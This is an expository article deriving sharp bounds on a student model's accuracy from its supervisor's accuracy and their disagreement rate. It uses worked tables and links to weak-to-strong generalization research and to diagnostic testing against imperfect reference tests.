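# Sharp bounds on student accuracy from supervisor accuracy and disagreement rate

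## What is known and what is hidden when a student is compared with its supervisor

Developers often train a machine-learning model (the student) on labels from a less capable source (the supervisor), such as a smaller model or a person who only half understands the task. The student sometimes ends up more accurate than the supervisor, because it has knowledge of its own and does not learn every mistake in the labels. But when nobody has the correct answers, the student can only be compared with the supervisor, and where the two disagree, the comparison does not show which is right. If we know how often the supervisor is right and how often the two disagree, how accurate or inaccurate can the student be?

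In AI research, the hope that a student will surpass its supervisor is called weak-to-strong generalization, a term from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to study in advance how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, so they used a small model in place of the people. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. In nearly every setting, the larger model outperformed the small one. On language tasks, with GPT-4 as the student and a model of about GPT-2's level as the supervisor, the student typically closed about half the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reached when trained on correct labels. These measurements required correct labels for the test questions, and the researchers note that no such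 labels will exist for tasks beyond human evaluation. They end the paper with several open questions, including whether a model's error on new questions can be reliably estimated without any labels.

Training methods have since advanced faster than the answer to that question. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine AI agents to search for better ways of training a student on a weak supervisor's labels. The agents closed 97% of the gap on a task of judging chat responses, where two human researchers had closed 23% after a week. All of these scores came from a remote server that held the true labels. Anthropic explains in its plain-language account, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), that the team picked the problem partly because it has a single objective measure of success. When the team tried one of the methods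 on a production model, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. So a large gain on one labelled task is a poor guide to the gain on another, and without labels, people have to reason from what they can observe.

### Five kinds of question

The supervisor and the student answer the same questions, each of which has one correct answer, called its true label. Supervisor accuracy, *a*, is the share of questions the supervisor answers correctly, and student accuracy, *s*, is the share the student answers correctly. The disagreement rate, *d*, is the share of questions on which they give different answers.

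Anyone who has both sets of answers can measure *d* without any true labels. Free-form answers require some care because the same answer can be written in several ways. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, describe an automatic grader that gave a model no credit for the tension in a rope, P/(3√6), because the reference solution had the equivalent expression √6P/18. Counting equivalent answers as disagreements would make the disagreement rate too high.

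Supervisor accuracy has to come from outside the two sets of answers, for instance from comparable questions whose answers later became known. Medicine has the same difficulty with reference tests, the established tests that researchers judge new ones against. Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, mentions autopsies, biopsies and patients' reactions to a specific treatment as ways doctors learn how good a reference test is. For now, we assume that the supervisor's accuracy, *a*, is known exactly.

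True labels would sort every question into one of five cells:

| Cell | Supervisor | Student | Answers | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | right | right | same | *a* − *n* |
| New error | right | wrong | different | *n* |
| Correction | wrong | right | different | *c* |
| Same error | wrong | wrong | same | 1 − *a* − *c* − *m* |
| Differing errors | wrong | wrong | different | *m* |

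The supervisor is right in the first two rows, so their shares add up to *a*, and the other three add up to 1 − *a*. The student is right where both are right and where it makes a correction. Adding those two shares gives the first identity:

*s* = *a* + *c* − *n*

The two answers differ in the rows for new errors, corrections and differing errors, which gives the second:

*d* = *c* + *n* + *m*

According to the first identity, the student's accuracy equals the supervisor's accuracy plus the share of questions where the student corrects the supervisor, minus the share where it makes a new error. Questions on which the two agree drop out of the comparison because they add the same amount to both accuracies, whether the shared answer is right or wrong. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation and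 shows that it fails for F1, a common score that combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Under F1, the true labels of the agreed questions can change which of two models scores higher. Everything here concerns accuracy, which is the easier case.

The difficulty is in the second identity, because the observer can see its left side but none of the three terms on its right. If each question has only two possible answers, the student and supervisor must agree whenever both are wrong, so *m* = 0 and *d* = *c* + *n*. The observer still knows only the sum of corrections and new errors, while the student's advantage over the supervisor is the difference, *c* − *n*.

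### One set of answers, two answer keys

Take 1,000 two-answer questions and a supervisor that is right on 800 of them, so that *a* = 0.80. In Case A the student disagrees with the supervisor on 100 questions (*d* = 0.10). In Case B it disagrees on 250 (*d* = 0.25), which is more than the supervisor's 200 errors, so that some of the disagreements have to be the student's own mistakes. Case A is the simpler one to begin with. Here are two ways to fill in its cells:

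| Case A, number of questions | All disagreements are corrections | All disagreements are new errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 800 | 700 |
| New errors | 0 | 100 |
| Corrections | 100 | 0 |
| Same error | 100 | 200 |
| Student accuracy | 0.90 | 0.70 |

In both columns the supervisor gets 800 questions right and the two disagree on 100. All thousand pairs of answers could also be identical in both columns, with only the answer key different, so one can't tell from the answers alone which key is correct. Under the first key the student has half the supervisor's error rate, and under the second its error rate is 50% higher than the supervisor's. Mixtures fit equally well. For example, if the student makes 60 corrections and 40 new errors, its accuracy is 0.82.

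The two answer keys differ in where they put the supervisor's 200 errors. Under the first, 100 are on questions where the student gives the other answer and 100 are among the 900 questions where the two agree, so 89% of the agreed answers are right. Under the second, all 200 are among those 900 questions, so 78% of the agreed answers are right.

The same problem arises when a new medical test is compared with an imperfect older one. If the two agree poorly, the new test may be better than the old one or it may simply be inaccurate. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) states that there is "no statistical solution" for telling which. It adds that two tests can also agree well and both be poor.

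A common workaround is to treat the supervisor's answers as the true labels and score the student against them. The resulting score is the rate of agreement, 1 − *d*. In Case A it is 0.90 under either key, which equals the student's real accuracy under the first key but overstates it by 20 points under the second. This score cannot show whether the student has overtaken the supervisor, because the supervisor scores 1.00 against its own answers and the student can at best equal that by copying them. A perfect student would contradict this supervisor on 200 questions and score 0.80. Obradović notes that medical studies that assume the reference test is perfect can likewise never show a new test to be better than the reference, even when it is.

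A score measured against an imperfect reference can also overstate accuracy. The final results of a manufacturer's study implied that its widely used COVID-19 antigen test missed 15.4% of infections, as judged by a laboratory test. Obradović reanalyzed the same data, assuming that the laboratory test detected only 90% of infections and gave no false positives. Under those assumptions, the antigen test missed between 20% and 23.9% of infections.

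When current AI models are marked wrong, the fault often lies in the benchmark rather than the model. Ansari and colleagues had physicists re-examine questions from three public-source physics benchmarks on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. The physicists attributed 148 of the 152 cases to faulty questions, reference solutions or grading, and only four to the model. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in identifying which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. The best models now reach about 95% on this task, so mistakes in the reference labels help decide which model ranks first, and a model that departs from a wrong label is "penalized for being right". In terms of the five cells, many of these apparent errors were corrections. Experts had to establish this question by question, because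 the agreement scores would have been the same had the models been at fault.

### Why more questions do not help

A larger test does not narrow the range of possible student accuracies. Suppose the test has 100,000 questions, with *a* and *d* as in Case A. The student and supervisor then disagree on 10,000 questions. The student's accuracy is still 0.90 if all of these disagreements are corrections and 0.70 if all are new errors.

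A larger test does reduce sampling error. If the thousand questions are a random sample from a much bigger pool, the disagreement rate in the pool need not be exactly 0.10. The usual 95% margin is about 0.02 either way. It falls to about 0.002 with 100,000 questions and continues towards zero as the sample grows. The gap between 0.70 and 0.90 exists because the true labels are missing, so adding more unlabelled questions does not narrow it. Economists call this second kind of uncertainty an identification problem. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the formal distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans in 1949. Manski advises that more data will not solve an identification problem but better data may, which here would mean true labels for at least some of the questions.

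Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a result of this sort for language models that serve as labellers. The task is to estimate, for example, what share of a set of texts is toxic from the models' yes-or-no verdicts alone. They allow the models' errors to be related in any way, because models share training data and are sometimes trained on one another's output, as a student is when it is trained on its supervisor's labels. With no outside information on how the verdicts relate to the truth, every share from 0 to 1 is consistent with the verdicts. This is because the verdicts could follow the same pattern for toxic and harmless texts, in which case they would carry no information about how many texts are toxic. For any sample size, a method that always reports an interval and is guaranteed to cover the true share 95% of the time, whatever the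 truth may be, must report the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

Outside calibration, such as a minimum rate at which a model recognises toxic texts, narrows the range in their results. Here, supervisor accuracy serves that purpose. Without it, a disagreement rate of 0.10 on two-answer questions is compatible with any student accuracy. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) works out what follows from the answers alone. Two experts who disagree cannot both be perfect, but two who agree on everything may both be perfect or both be wrong throughout. Once the supervisor's accuracy is known, complete agreement becomes the most informative result because, as Burns and colleagues note, the student's accuracy must then equal the supervisor's.

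A quantity is partially identified, in Manski's definition, when the data and the assumptions confine it to a set that is smaller than the logically possible range but larger than a single point. In the 1850s the logician George Boole was already asking what the separate probabilities of two events imply about their joint probability, which is close to the problem of the five cells. Economists built a systematic theory of partial identification from the 1990s on. They usually treat the observable quantities as known without sampling error. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, a review from 2020, explains that this convention separates the question of what the data could ever reveal from the question of how well a finite sample estimates it. The same convention applies to *a* and *d* from here on.

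An interval for the student's accuracy can be correct and still wasteful. "Between 0.50 and 1.00" is a true statement about Case A, but it includes values that no answer key could produce. An interval is sharp if it leaves out every such value and if each value it keeps is attainable, meaning that some way of filling the cells fits the data and the assumptions and yields exactly that accuracy. For Case A the sharp interval runs from 0.70 to 0.90. (With exactly 1,000 questions the attainable values lie 0.002 apart, since turning one new error into a correction changes the difference between the two counts by two.)

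Every value in a sharp interval is attainable given *a* and *d*, so any narrower claim needs a further assumption. For example, *a* and *d* alone do not show that the student in Case A is at least 0.80 accurate, and so no worse than its supervisor. Anyone who reports this has added an assumption about the hidden cells, perhaps without noticing. The assumption may be a good one, but Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. It therefore matters how much each assumption narrows the interval and how well it is justified.

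## The interval of possible student accuracies

In Case A, the student's accuracy reached its upper limit of 0.90 when the answer key made every disagreement a correction, and its lower limit of 0.70 when the key made every disagreement a new error. The same reasoning gives a formula for the limits at any supervisor accuracy and disagreement rate, using only the two identities and the fact that no cell can hold a negative share of the questions.

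### Two possible answers

With two possible answers there are no differing errors, so every disagreement that is not a correction is a new error: *n* = *d* − *c*. Putting this into the first identity, *s* = *a* + *c* − *n*, gives

*s* = *a* − *d* + 2*c*

Since *a* and *d* are known, the only unknown on the right is the share of corrections. It is doubled because, with the number of disagreements fixed, each extra correction also means one fewer new error.

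The identity is an old result in new notation. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) discusses work by Platanios and colleagues, who wrote the agreement rate of two classifiers (systems that sort items into fixed categories) in terms of each one's error rate and the rate at which both err. In the notation used here, their equation is 1 − *d* = 1 − (1 − *a*) − (1 − *s*) + 2(1 − *a* − *c*), and solving it for *s* gives the line above.

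To find how large or small *c* can be, write all four cells in terms of it:

| Cell | Share of all questions | Not negative only if |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | *a* − *d* + *c* | *c* ≥ *d* − *a* |
| New error | *d* − *c* | *c* ≤ *d* |
| Correction | *c* | *c* ≥ 0 |
| Same error | 1 − *a* − *c* | *c* ≤ 1 − *a* |

The two upper limits hold because the student cannot correct more errors than the supervisor makes, or make more corrections than there are disagreements. The first row matters only when the disagreements outnumber the questions the supervisor gets right. The excess disagreements must then fall on questions the supervisor gets wrong, and because each question has only two possible answers, the student gets those questions right.

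So *c* lies between max(0, *d* − *a*) and min(1 − *a*, *d*). If *d* is at most *a*, the smallest *c* is zero and the student's accuracy is *a* − *d*. If *d* is larger, the smallest *c* is *d* − *a*, and the accuracy comes to *d* − *a*. Either way the lower end is the distance between *a* and *d*. At the upper end, if *d* is at most 1 − *a*, every disagreement can be a correction and the accuracy is *a* + *d*. Otherwise only 1 − *a* of them can be, and the accuracy is 2 − *a* − *d*. The smaller of those two numbers is always the right one, and a single expression covers both:

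|*a* − *d*| ≤ *s* ≤ 1 − |1 − *a* − *d*|

The width of the interval is twice the difference between the largest and smallest possible *c*, which simplifies to 2 × min(*a*, 1 − *a*, *d*, 1 − *d*).

For Case A, the formula returns the interval from 0.70 to 0.90. For Case B, with *d* = 0.25, the lower end is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 and the upper end is 2 − 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.95. Here is how the interval changes with the disagreement rate when the supervisor is right on 80% of two-answer questions:

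| Disagreement rate | Lowest student accuracy | Highest student accuracy | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.10 (Case A) | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 (Case B) | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

Up to a disagreement rate of 0.20, the interval is 0.80 plus or minus *d*, centred on the supervisor's own accuracy, so one cannot tell from the two numbers whether the student is better or worse. Above 0.20, disagreements outnumber the supervisor's errors. The excess must be new errors by the student, so the whole interval shifts down at constant width as *d* increases. Case B is in this range. At least 50 of its 250 disagreements are the student's own mistakes, whatever the answer key, so the student cannot be perfect.

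The interval's width never exceeds 2(1 − *a*), which is 0.40 here and would be 0.10 for a supervisor with 95% accuracy. The interval is therefore fairly narrow for a good supervisor even when supervisor and student often disagree, but for a mediocre one it is narrow only if the two almost always agree or, on two-answer questions, almost always disagree.

### Why the interval cannot be narrower

The derivation shows that no accuracy outside the interval is possible. For the interval to be sharp, every accuracy inside it must be possible too, and the way to prove that is to build a table of cells for each one. For Case B, the two ends and the point halfway between them look like this:

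| Case B, number of questions | Fewest corrections | Halfway | Most corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 550 | 650 | 750 |
| New errors | 250 | 150 | 50 |
| Corrections | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Same error | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Student accuracy | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

In each column, the entries add up to 1,000, the supervisor is right on 800 questions, and the student and supervisor disagree on 250. The middle column is the equal-weight average of the outer two, but any weighted average of them is also valid, because it has no negative entries and keeps the same *a* and *d*. As the weight shifts from the first column to the last, student accuracy rises steadily from 0.55 to 0.95. Putting five eighths of the weight on the last column gives 125 corrections, 125 new errors and a student exactly as accurate as its supervisor. The same argument works for any *a* and *d*, using weighted averages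 of the tables for the smallest and largest *c*.

If all that is known about the supervisor is its overall accuracy, no pattern in the full list of answers can rule out any part of the interval. For any list with 250 disagreements and any number of corrections *c* from 0 to 200, there is a possible answer key with the supervisor right on 800 questions. In this key, the student's answer is correct on *c* of the disagreed questions and the supervisor's answer is correct on the rest. The shared answer is wrong on 200 − *c* of the 750 questions where they agree, and correct on the others.

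Whether bounds are sharp therefore depends on what the observer is assumed to know. Chen and colleagues draw this distinction for the share of true positives in a set of items labelled by language models. When the models' verdicts are combined into a graded score, knowing the distribution of scores can sometimes tighten bounds that are sharp given only the average. It can't tighten them for a yes-or-no score, because the average already determines the distribution. In the student's case, the list of answers becomes more useful when the observer knows the supervisor's accuracy separately for different groups of questions.

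In that problem, the limits can also contradict each other, so that no share of positives is possible. This shows that there is a mistake in the assumed accuracies of the labellers. We can't check *a* and *d* in this way, because max(0, *d* − *a*) is never larger than min(1 − *a*, *d*) and there is always some way to fill the cells. We therefore can't use the disagreement rate to detect an overestimate of the supervisor's accuracy.

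The interval also doesn't show which of its values are likely. Treating all possible answer keys as equally probable would give an estimate, but it assumes that the supervisor is no more likely to be wrong where the student disagrees with it than where the student agrees. Anyone who trains a student to surpass its supervisor is hoping that this assumption is false. In Case A, a tenth of all questions are disagreements, so most of the keys that give the supervisor 200 errors put about 20 of them among the 100 disagreements. The student would then be about 74% accurate, which is worse than its supervisor.

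### Three or more possible answers

On multiple-choice questions with more than two options, and on free-form questions, the student and supervisor can both be wrong with different answers. The second identity then becomes *d* = *c* + *n* + *m*, and there are two unknowns instead of one.

The upper end does not change. A differing error uses up one disagreement and one supervisor error without giving the student a right answer, so the student's best case contains no differing errors and has the same table as with two answers.

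At the lower end, the student does worst when it makes no corrections. If *d* is at most *a*, all the disagreements can be new errors, which leaves an accuracy of *a* − *d*, as before. If *d* is larger than *a*, the new errors use up every question the supervisor gets right and the remaining disagreements fall on the supervisor's errors. With two answers the student would have to be right there. With three or more it can be wrong in its own way, and its accuracy can be zero. So the interval is

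max(0, *a* − *d*) ≤ *s* ≤ 1 − |1 − *a* − *d*|

The interval is sharp for the same reasons. As before, mixing the tables for its two endpoints gives every accuracy between them. Any list of answers can also be matched with a suitable answer key, because when the student's and supervisor's answers differ, there is always a third answer that could be the true label.

Both worked cases have *d* below *a*, so their intervals would be the same with ten possible answers as with two. The versions come apart on hard questions. Suppose a supervisor is right on 400 of 1,000 questions and the student disagrees with it on 700. That is not an extravagant amount of disagreement, since a perfect student would disagree on 600. These are the worst cases for the student:

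| Number of questions | Two possible answers | Four possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0 | 0 |
| New errors | 400 | 400 |
| Corrections | 300 | 0 |
| Same error | 300 | 300 |
| Differing errors | none possible | 300 |
| Student accuracy | 0.30 | 0 |

The upper end is 0.90 in both versions, so extra answer options only reduce the lower end of the interval from 0.30 to 0.

Knowing the number of differing errors would narrow the interval considerably. If 40 of the 100 disagreements in Case A were differing errors, only 60 would be left to divide between corrections and new errors, and the student's accuracy would lie between 0.74 and 0.86. But counting the differing errors requires true labels or other outside evidence. A wide variety of answers is not enough, because when two answers differ, the observer can infer that at least one is wrong but not whether both are.

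### The same limits from two older inequalities

There is a quick way to see part of this result. If the student is wrong on a question, then either it disagrees with the supervisor or the two share a wrong answer. The student's error rate is therefore at most the disagreement rate plus the supervisor's error rate:

1 − *s* ≤ *d* + (1 − *a*)

This is the triangle inequality, the rule that a route through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. It applies because the share of questions on which two sets of answers differ behaves like a distance. The three points are the student's answers, the supervisor's answers and the true labels. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call the resulting limit "trivial" and use it as the baseline that a useful theory has to beat. Rearranging the limit gives *s* ≥ *a* − *d*, which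 is the lower end of the interval when each question has three or more possible answers.

The supervisor's error rate, the student's error rate and the disagreement rate *d* satisfy the triangle inequality, so each is at most the sum of the other two. If *a* is the supervisor's accuracy and *s* is the student's, this means that *s* is at least *a* − *d* and at most both *a* + *d* and 2 − *a* − *d*. Since accuracy also cannot be negative, these bounds give the whole interval when there are three or more possible answers.

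Accuracy has one more constraint when each question has only two possible answers. At least two of the student's answer, the supervisor's answer and the correct answer must then be the same, so at most two of the three pairs can differ. The three distances therefore add up to at most 2, or (1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*) + *d* ≤ 2, which simplifies to *s* ≥ *d* − *a*. This lower limit no longer applies when a third answer is possible.

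The triangle inequality also limits the error from the common shortcut of scoring the student against the supervisor's answers. This score, 1 − *d*, differs from the student's true accuracy by at most the supervisor's error rate. If the supervisor is wrong on 20% of questions, the score can be off by up to 20 percentage points. In Case B, the score of 0.75 is the middle of the interval, so it may be too high or too low.

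Measurements by Lang and colleagues show how loose the triangle inequality can be. They trained a simple classifier, the student, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Its supervisor was a crude rule that checked only whether "incredible" or "horrible" appeared more often. Among negative reviews that the rule could label, the rule was wrong on 11%, and the student disagreed with it on at most 12% over five training runs. The triangle inequality therefore limits the student's error to 23%, but the highest error in any run was 4%. Among positive reviews, the rule was wrong on 33% and the student disagreed with it on at most 29%, which gives a limit of 62%, but the highest error was 35%. The student was thus far more accurate than the rule on negative reviews and, in at least one run, slightly less accurate on positive ones. The triangle inequality allows both outcomes. Lang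 and colleagues obtain tighter limits by adding assumptions about how the student treats similar inputs.

The second inequality limits the probability that two events both happen. If one event has probability *p* and the other *q*, the probability of both is at least max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and at most min(*p*, *q*). The mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived these limits explicitly in 1935, though they were implicit in Boole's work. Here the first event is that the supervisor is wrong, with probability 1 − *a*, and the second is that the student's and supervisor's answers differ, with probability *d*. On two-answer questions, both happen exactly when the student makes a correction, so *c* lies between max(0, *d* − *a*) and min(1 − *a*, *d*), the same range that the table of cells gives. On questions with more than two possible answers, these limits apply to the combined probability of corrections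 and differing errors.

Obradović uses Fréchet's limits to derive intervals for the performance of a new medical test, without assuming anything about how its errors relate to those of the reference test. The intervals cover two measures, the share of ill people a test detects and the share of healthy people it clears. In his first example, both measures are 0.90 for the reference test, each test is positive half the time, and the two tests disagree on 10% of people. Both measures for the new test can then be anywhere from 0.80 to 1.00, provided they rise and fall together. The formula for two answers, with *a* = 0.90 and *d* = 0.10, gives the same range for the new test's accuracy, so the new test may be better than the reference.

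*Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues, 2023) treats a closely related problem in machine learning. It considers classifiers trained on weak labels, which come from rough rules, crowd workers or other models. A developer can observe how the weak labels relate to the classifier's answers and can estimate how they relate to the truth, but has no data linking the classifier's answers directly to the truth. This information doesn't determine the classifier's accuracy, so the paper's method uses optimization to compute the lowest and highest possible values, given an estimated probability of each true label for every combination of weak labels. When the only inputs are *a* and *d*, the optimization is simple enough to do by hand.

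Lam and Stork (2003) posed nearly the same question in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*. They consider a classifier tested on labels from a human who makes mistakes at a known rate. Most of their analysis assumes that the labeller and classifier are statistically independent, and they use this to work out how many imperfectly labelled examples are worth one perfectly labelled example. They also derive upper and lower bounds on the classifier's true error rate when the two are not independent. According to Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, these bounds relate three quantities in the two-answer case: the classifier's true error rate (1 − *s* in the terms used here), the labeller's error rate (1 − *a*) and the classifier's apparent error rate when scored against the labeller (*d*). Su lists only a handful of earlier works on testing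 a classifier with imperfect labels, compared with a large literature on training one.

### Proving the student worse, and failing to prove it better

A developer who hopes that a student has overtaken its supervisor wants to know whether *s* is greater than *a*. The disagreement rate can settle this in one direction. The student can correct at most all of the supervisor's errors, a share of 1 − *a*. Any disagreements beyond that are new errors, and once these outnumber the corrections, the student must be the less accurate of the two. This happens when

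*d* > 2(1 − *a*)

For a supervisor with 80% accuracy, the threshold is 0.40. If the student and supervisor disagree on 450 of 1,000 questions, the student can correct at most 200 supervisor errors and must make at least 250 new ones, so its accuracy is at most 0.75. At a disagreement rate of exactly 0.40, the student can at most match the supervisor's accuracy. The threshold falls as the supervisor improves. If the supervisor is right 95% of the time, a student that disagrees with it on more than a tenth of the questions must be less accurate. The same reasoning holds for any number of possible answers, because the upper end of the interval is the same in both versions.

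The bounds could prove that the student is more accurate than its supervisor only if the lower end of the interval were above *a*. With three or more possible answers, this never happens, because at any disagreement rate the student may have made no corrections, in which case it is no more accurate than its supervisor. It also never happens with two possible answers if the supervisor is right at least half the time. If *d* is at most *a*, the student may again have made no corrections. If *d* is greater than *a*, the student must have made some corrections, but they guarantee an accuracy of only *d* − *a*, which is at most 1 − *a* and therefore at most *a*.

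So in ordinary circumstances, the disagreement rate can disprove the claim that the student has surpassed its supervisor but can never prove it, even when the rate is low. Low disagreement brings the lower end of the interval closer to the supervisor's accuracy, *a*, and in Case A it guarantees that the student is at most 10 points worse. But the lower end reaches *a* only when the two agree on everything, in which case the student is no more accurate than the supervisor.

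Corrada-Emmanuel uses a similar asymmetry in his "no-knowledge alarms," which go off when no possible answer key would let all the judges in a group meet a required standard. One example uses 25 pairs of chatbot replies from a benchmark called MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better reply or declares a tie. The researchers who built the benchmark declared 10 ties, while GPT-4 declared three. From the judges' totals for each verdict, he calculates that at least one judge must be less than about 46% accurate on at least one of the three verdicts, whatever the correct verdicts are. An alarm set to any higher standard would therefore have gone off. Judges who don't set off an alarm may still be bad, because it stays silent whenever some answer key would let them all pass, even if that key is wrong.

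The disagreement rate guarantees that the student is more accurate than the supervisor only when there are two possible answers, the supervisor is right less than half the time, and the disagreement rate is above 2*a*. Suppose a supervisor is right on 400 of 1,000 questions and a student disagrees with it on 900. At most 400 of the disagreements can be new errors, so at least 500 are corrections. The student's accuracy is therefore between 0.50 and 0.70, compared with the supervisor's 0.40.

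The proof works because, when there are only two possible answers, the opposite of a usually wrong supervisor's answer is usually right. Reversing all of the supervisor's answers gives a supervisor with an accuracy of 0.60 that disagrees with the student on only 100 questions. The formula gives the same interval for the reversed supervisor, from 0.50 to 0.70, with the reversed supervisor's accuracy in the middle. The student is therefore certainly more accurate than the original supervisor, but not necessarily more accurate than the reversed one. Obradović sets such references aside at the outset because a medical test that is worse than chance becomes better than chance when its results are swapped. Reversal doesn't work with three or more possible answers, because knowing that one answer is wrong isn't enough to identify the right one.

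## Using where the supervisor errs, and allowing for doubt about its accuracy

We often know more about a supervisor than its overall accuracy. For example, it may be reliable on arithmetic but poor on chemistry. If we can sort the questions into such groups without seeing the true labels, and we know the supervisor's accuracy in each group, we can bound the student's accuracy group by group and add up the results. This requires no assumption about how the student's errors relate to the supervisor's.

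Suppose two-answer questions fall into two groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | All questions pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Supervisor accuracy | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Disagreement rate | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.196 |
| Interval for student accuracy | 0.65 to 0.85 | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.614 to 0.994 |

The last column applies the formula to the pooled figures and gives a wide interval for the student's accuracy. Weighting each group's bounds by its share of the questions and adding them gives a lower end of 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.93 = 0.874 and an upper end of 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.97 = 0.946. This interval is less than a fifth as wide as the pooled one and lies entirely above the supervisor's accuracy of 0.81, so the student must be more accurate than the supervisor. It is also sharp, because the answer key in one group does not constrain the key in the other.

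Suppose there are 1,000 questions, 200 of them in group 1. In that group, the supervisor is right on 50 questions and the student disagrees with it on 180. At most 50 of those disagreements can be new errors, so at least 130 are corrections, and the student gets at least 80 more questions right than the supervisor. In group 2 they disagree on only 16 questions, so the student gets at most 16 fewer right. Overall, the student therefore has at least 64 more right answers than the supervisor. The pooled figures don't give this guarantee because they allow all 196 disagreements to fall on questions the supervisor gets right.

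Here, knowing where the supervisor errs is more useful than knowing how often, because the guarantee hardly depends on the exact accuracies. If the supervisor is right on *r* of the 200 questions in group 1, the student gains at least 180 − 2*r* there, which exceeds the possible loss of 16 whenever *r* is below 82. So it is enough to know that the supervisor is less than 41% accurate in group 1, whatever its accuracy in group 2.

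The guarantee is weaker than it looks, though, because anyone who knows that a two-answer supervisor is usually wrong in group 1 can reverse its answers there. The repaired supervisor is 75% accurate in group 1 and 91% accurate overall, and it disagrees with the student on only 36 of the 1,000 questions. The student's interval is 0.91 plus or minus 0.036, so the student may be better or worse than the repaired supervisor. With three or more possible answers, reversal is impossible, but the guarantee also fails because the student could be wrong on every question in group 1. The lower end of the student's interval would then fall to 0.744.

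### When splitting the questions helps

Splitting does not always narrow the interval. On two-answer questions, the upper end falls only if disagreements outnumber the supervisor's errors in some groups and are fewer in others. The lower end rises only if the same is true of disagreements and the supervisor's right answers. The example above meets both conditions.

In Case A the supervisor makes 200 errors and the student disagrees with it on 100 questions. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 questions are easy, and these include 20 of the supervisor's errors and 60 of the disagreements. At most 20 of those 60 disagreements can be corrections, so at least 40 are new errors. On the other 500 questions, all 40 disagreements could be corrections. The student can have at most 820 right answers, so the interval for its accuracy shrinks from 0.70–0.90 to 0.70–0.82. If only 20 of the disagreements were on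 the easy questions, the interval would stay at 0.70–0.90.

The lower end stays at 0.70 in both versions because the disagreements don't outnumber the supervisor's right answers in either group, so the student may not have corrected any of the supervisor's errors. In any group where the supervisor is right at least half the time, the student may be no more accurate than the supervisor. Splitting can therefore prove the student better only if the supervisor is wrong more than half the time in at least one group of two-answer questions. Otherwise, splitting is mainly useful for ruling out high accuracies, which helps when a developer is tempted to assume the student is right in every disagreement.

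Recording who gave each answer can matter as much as recording the questions. Chen and colleagues bound the share of toxic texts in a set of 1,000 labelled by GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2. GPT-4 was right on 82% of the texts and Claude-2 on 53%. With each model's own error rates, the bounds on the toxic share are 0.497 and 0.707. An analyst who had kept only the number of toxic votes for each text would get wider bounds of 0.348 and 0.731, because a vote from Claude-2 would count the same as one from GPT-4. The actual share was 0.65.

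### Grouping by the supervisor's own answers

On yes-or-no questions, the supervisor's own answers supply two groups that anyone can observe. Obradović derives his sharp set for medical tests in this way. He assumes that we know how often the reference test detects the condition in ill people (*u*) and how often it clears healthy people (*v*). If the reference flags a share *f* of everyone tested, the share who are ill must be

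(*f* + *v* − 1) / (*u* + *v* − 1)

From this we can work out how many of the flagged people are ill and how many of the cleared people are healthy, which gives the reference's accuracy in each group. We can also observe the new test's results within each group, so we can apply Fréchet's limits to each group separately and add the results.

In his first example, both rates are 0.90 and the tests disagree on 10% of people. Out of 1,000 people, the reference flags 500 and clears 500. In each group, it is right about 450 people and the new test disagrees with it on 50. Because the two groups have the same counts, treating them separately gives the same range for the new test's accuracy as the pooled formula, 0.80 to 1.00.

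The new test also flags 500 people, so each additional ill person among them means one fewer healthy person. Its detection rate and clearance rate must therefore rise and fall together in this example. Obradović shows that treating the two rates as if they could vary separately gives needlessly wide bounds when the new test is later used to estimate how common an illness is.

When one answer is much rarer than the other, the reference's error rate differs between the people it flags and the people it clears, so splitting them helps more. Suppose both of the reference's rates are still 0.90, but only 100 of the 1,000 people are ill. The reference flags 180 people, of whom 90 are ill, and clears 820, of whom 810 are healthy. Suppose the new test disagrees with it on 100 people, 60 of them among those it cleared. The reference made only 10 errors in that group, so at least 50 of the 60 disagreements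 are new errors. Even if all 40 disagreements among the flagged people are corrections, the new test can at best match the reference's overall accuracy of 0.90, whereas the pooled formula would allow an accuracy of 1.

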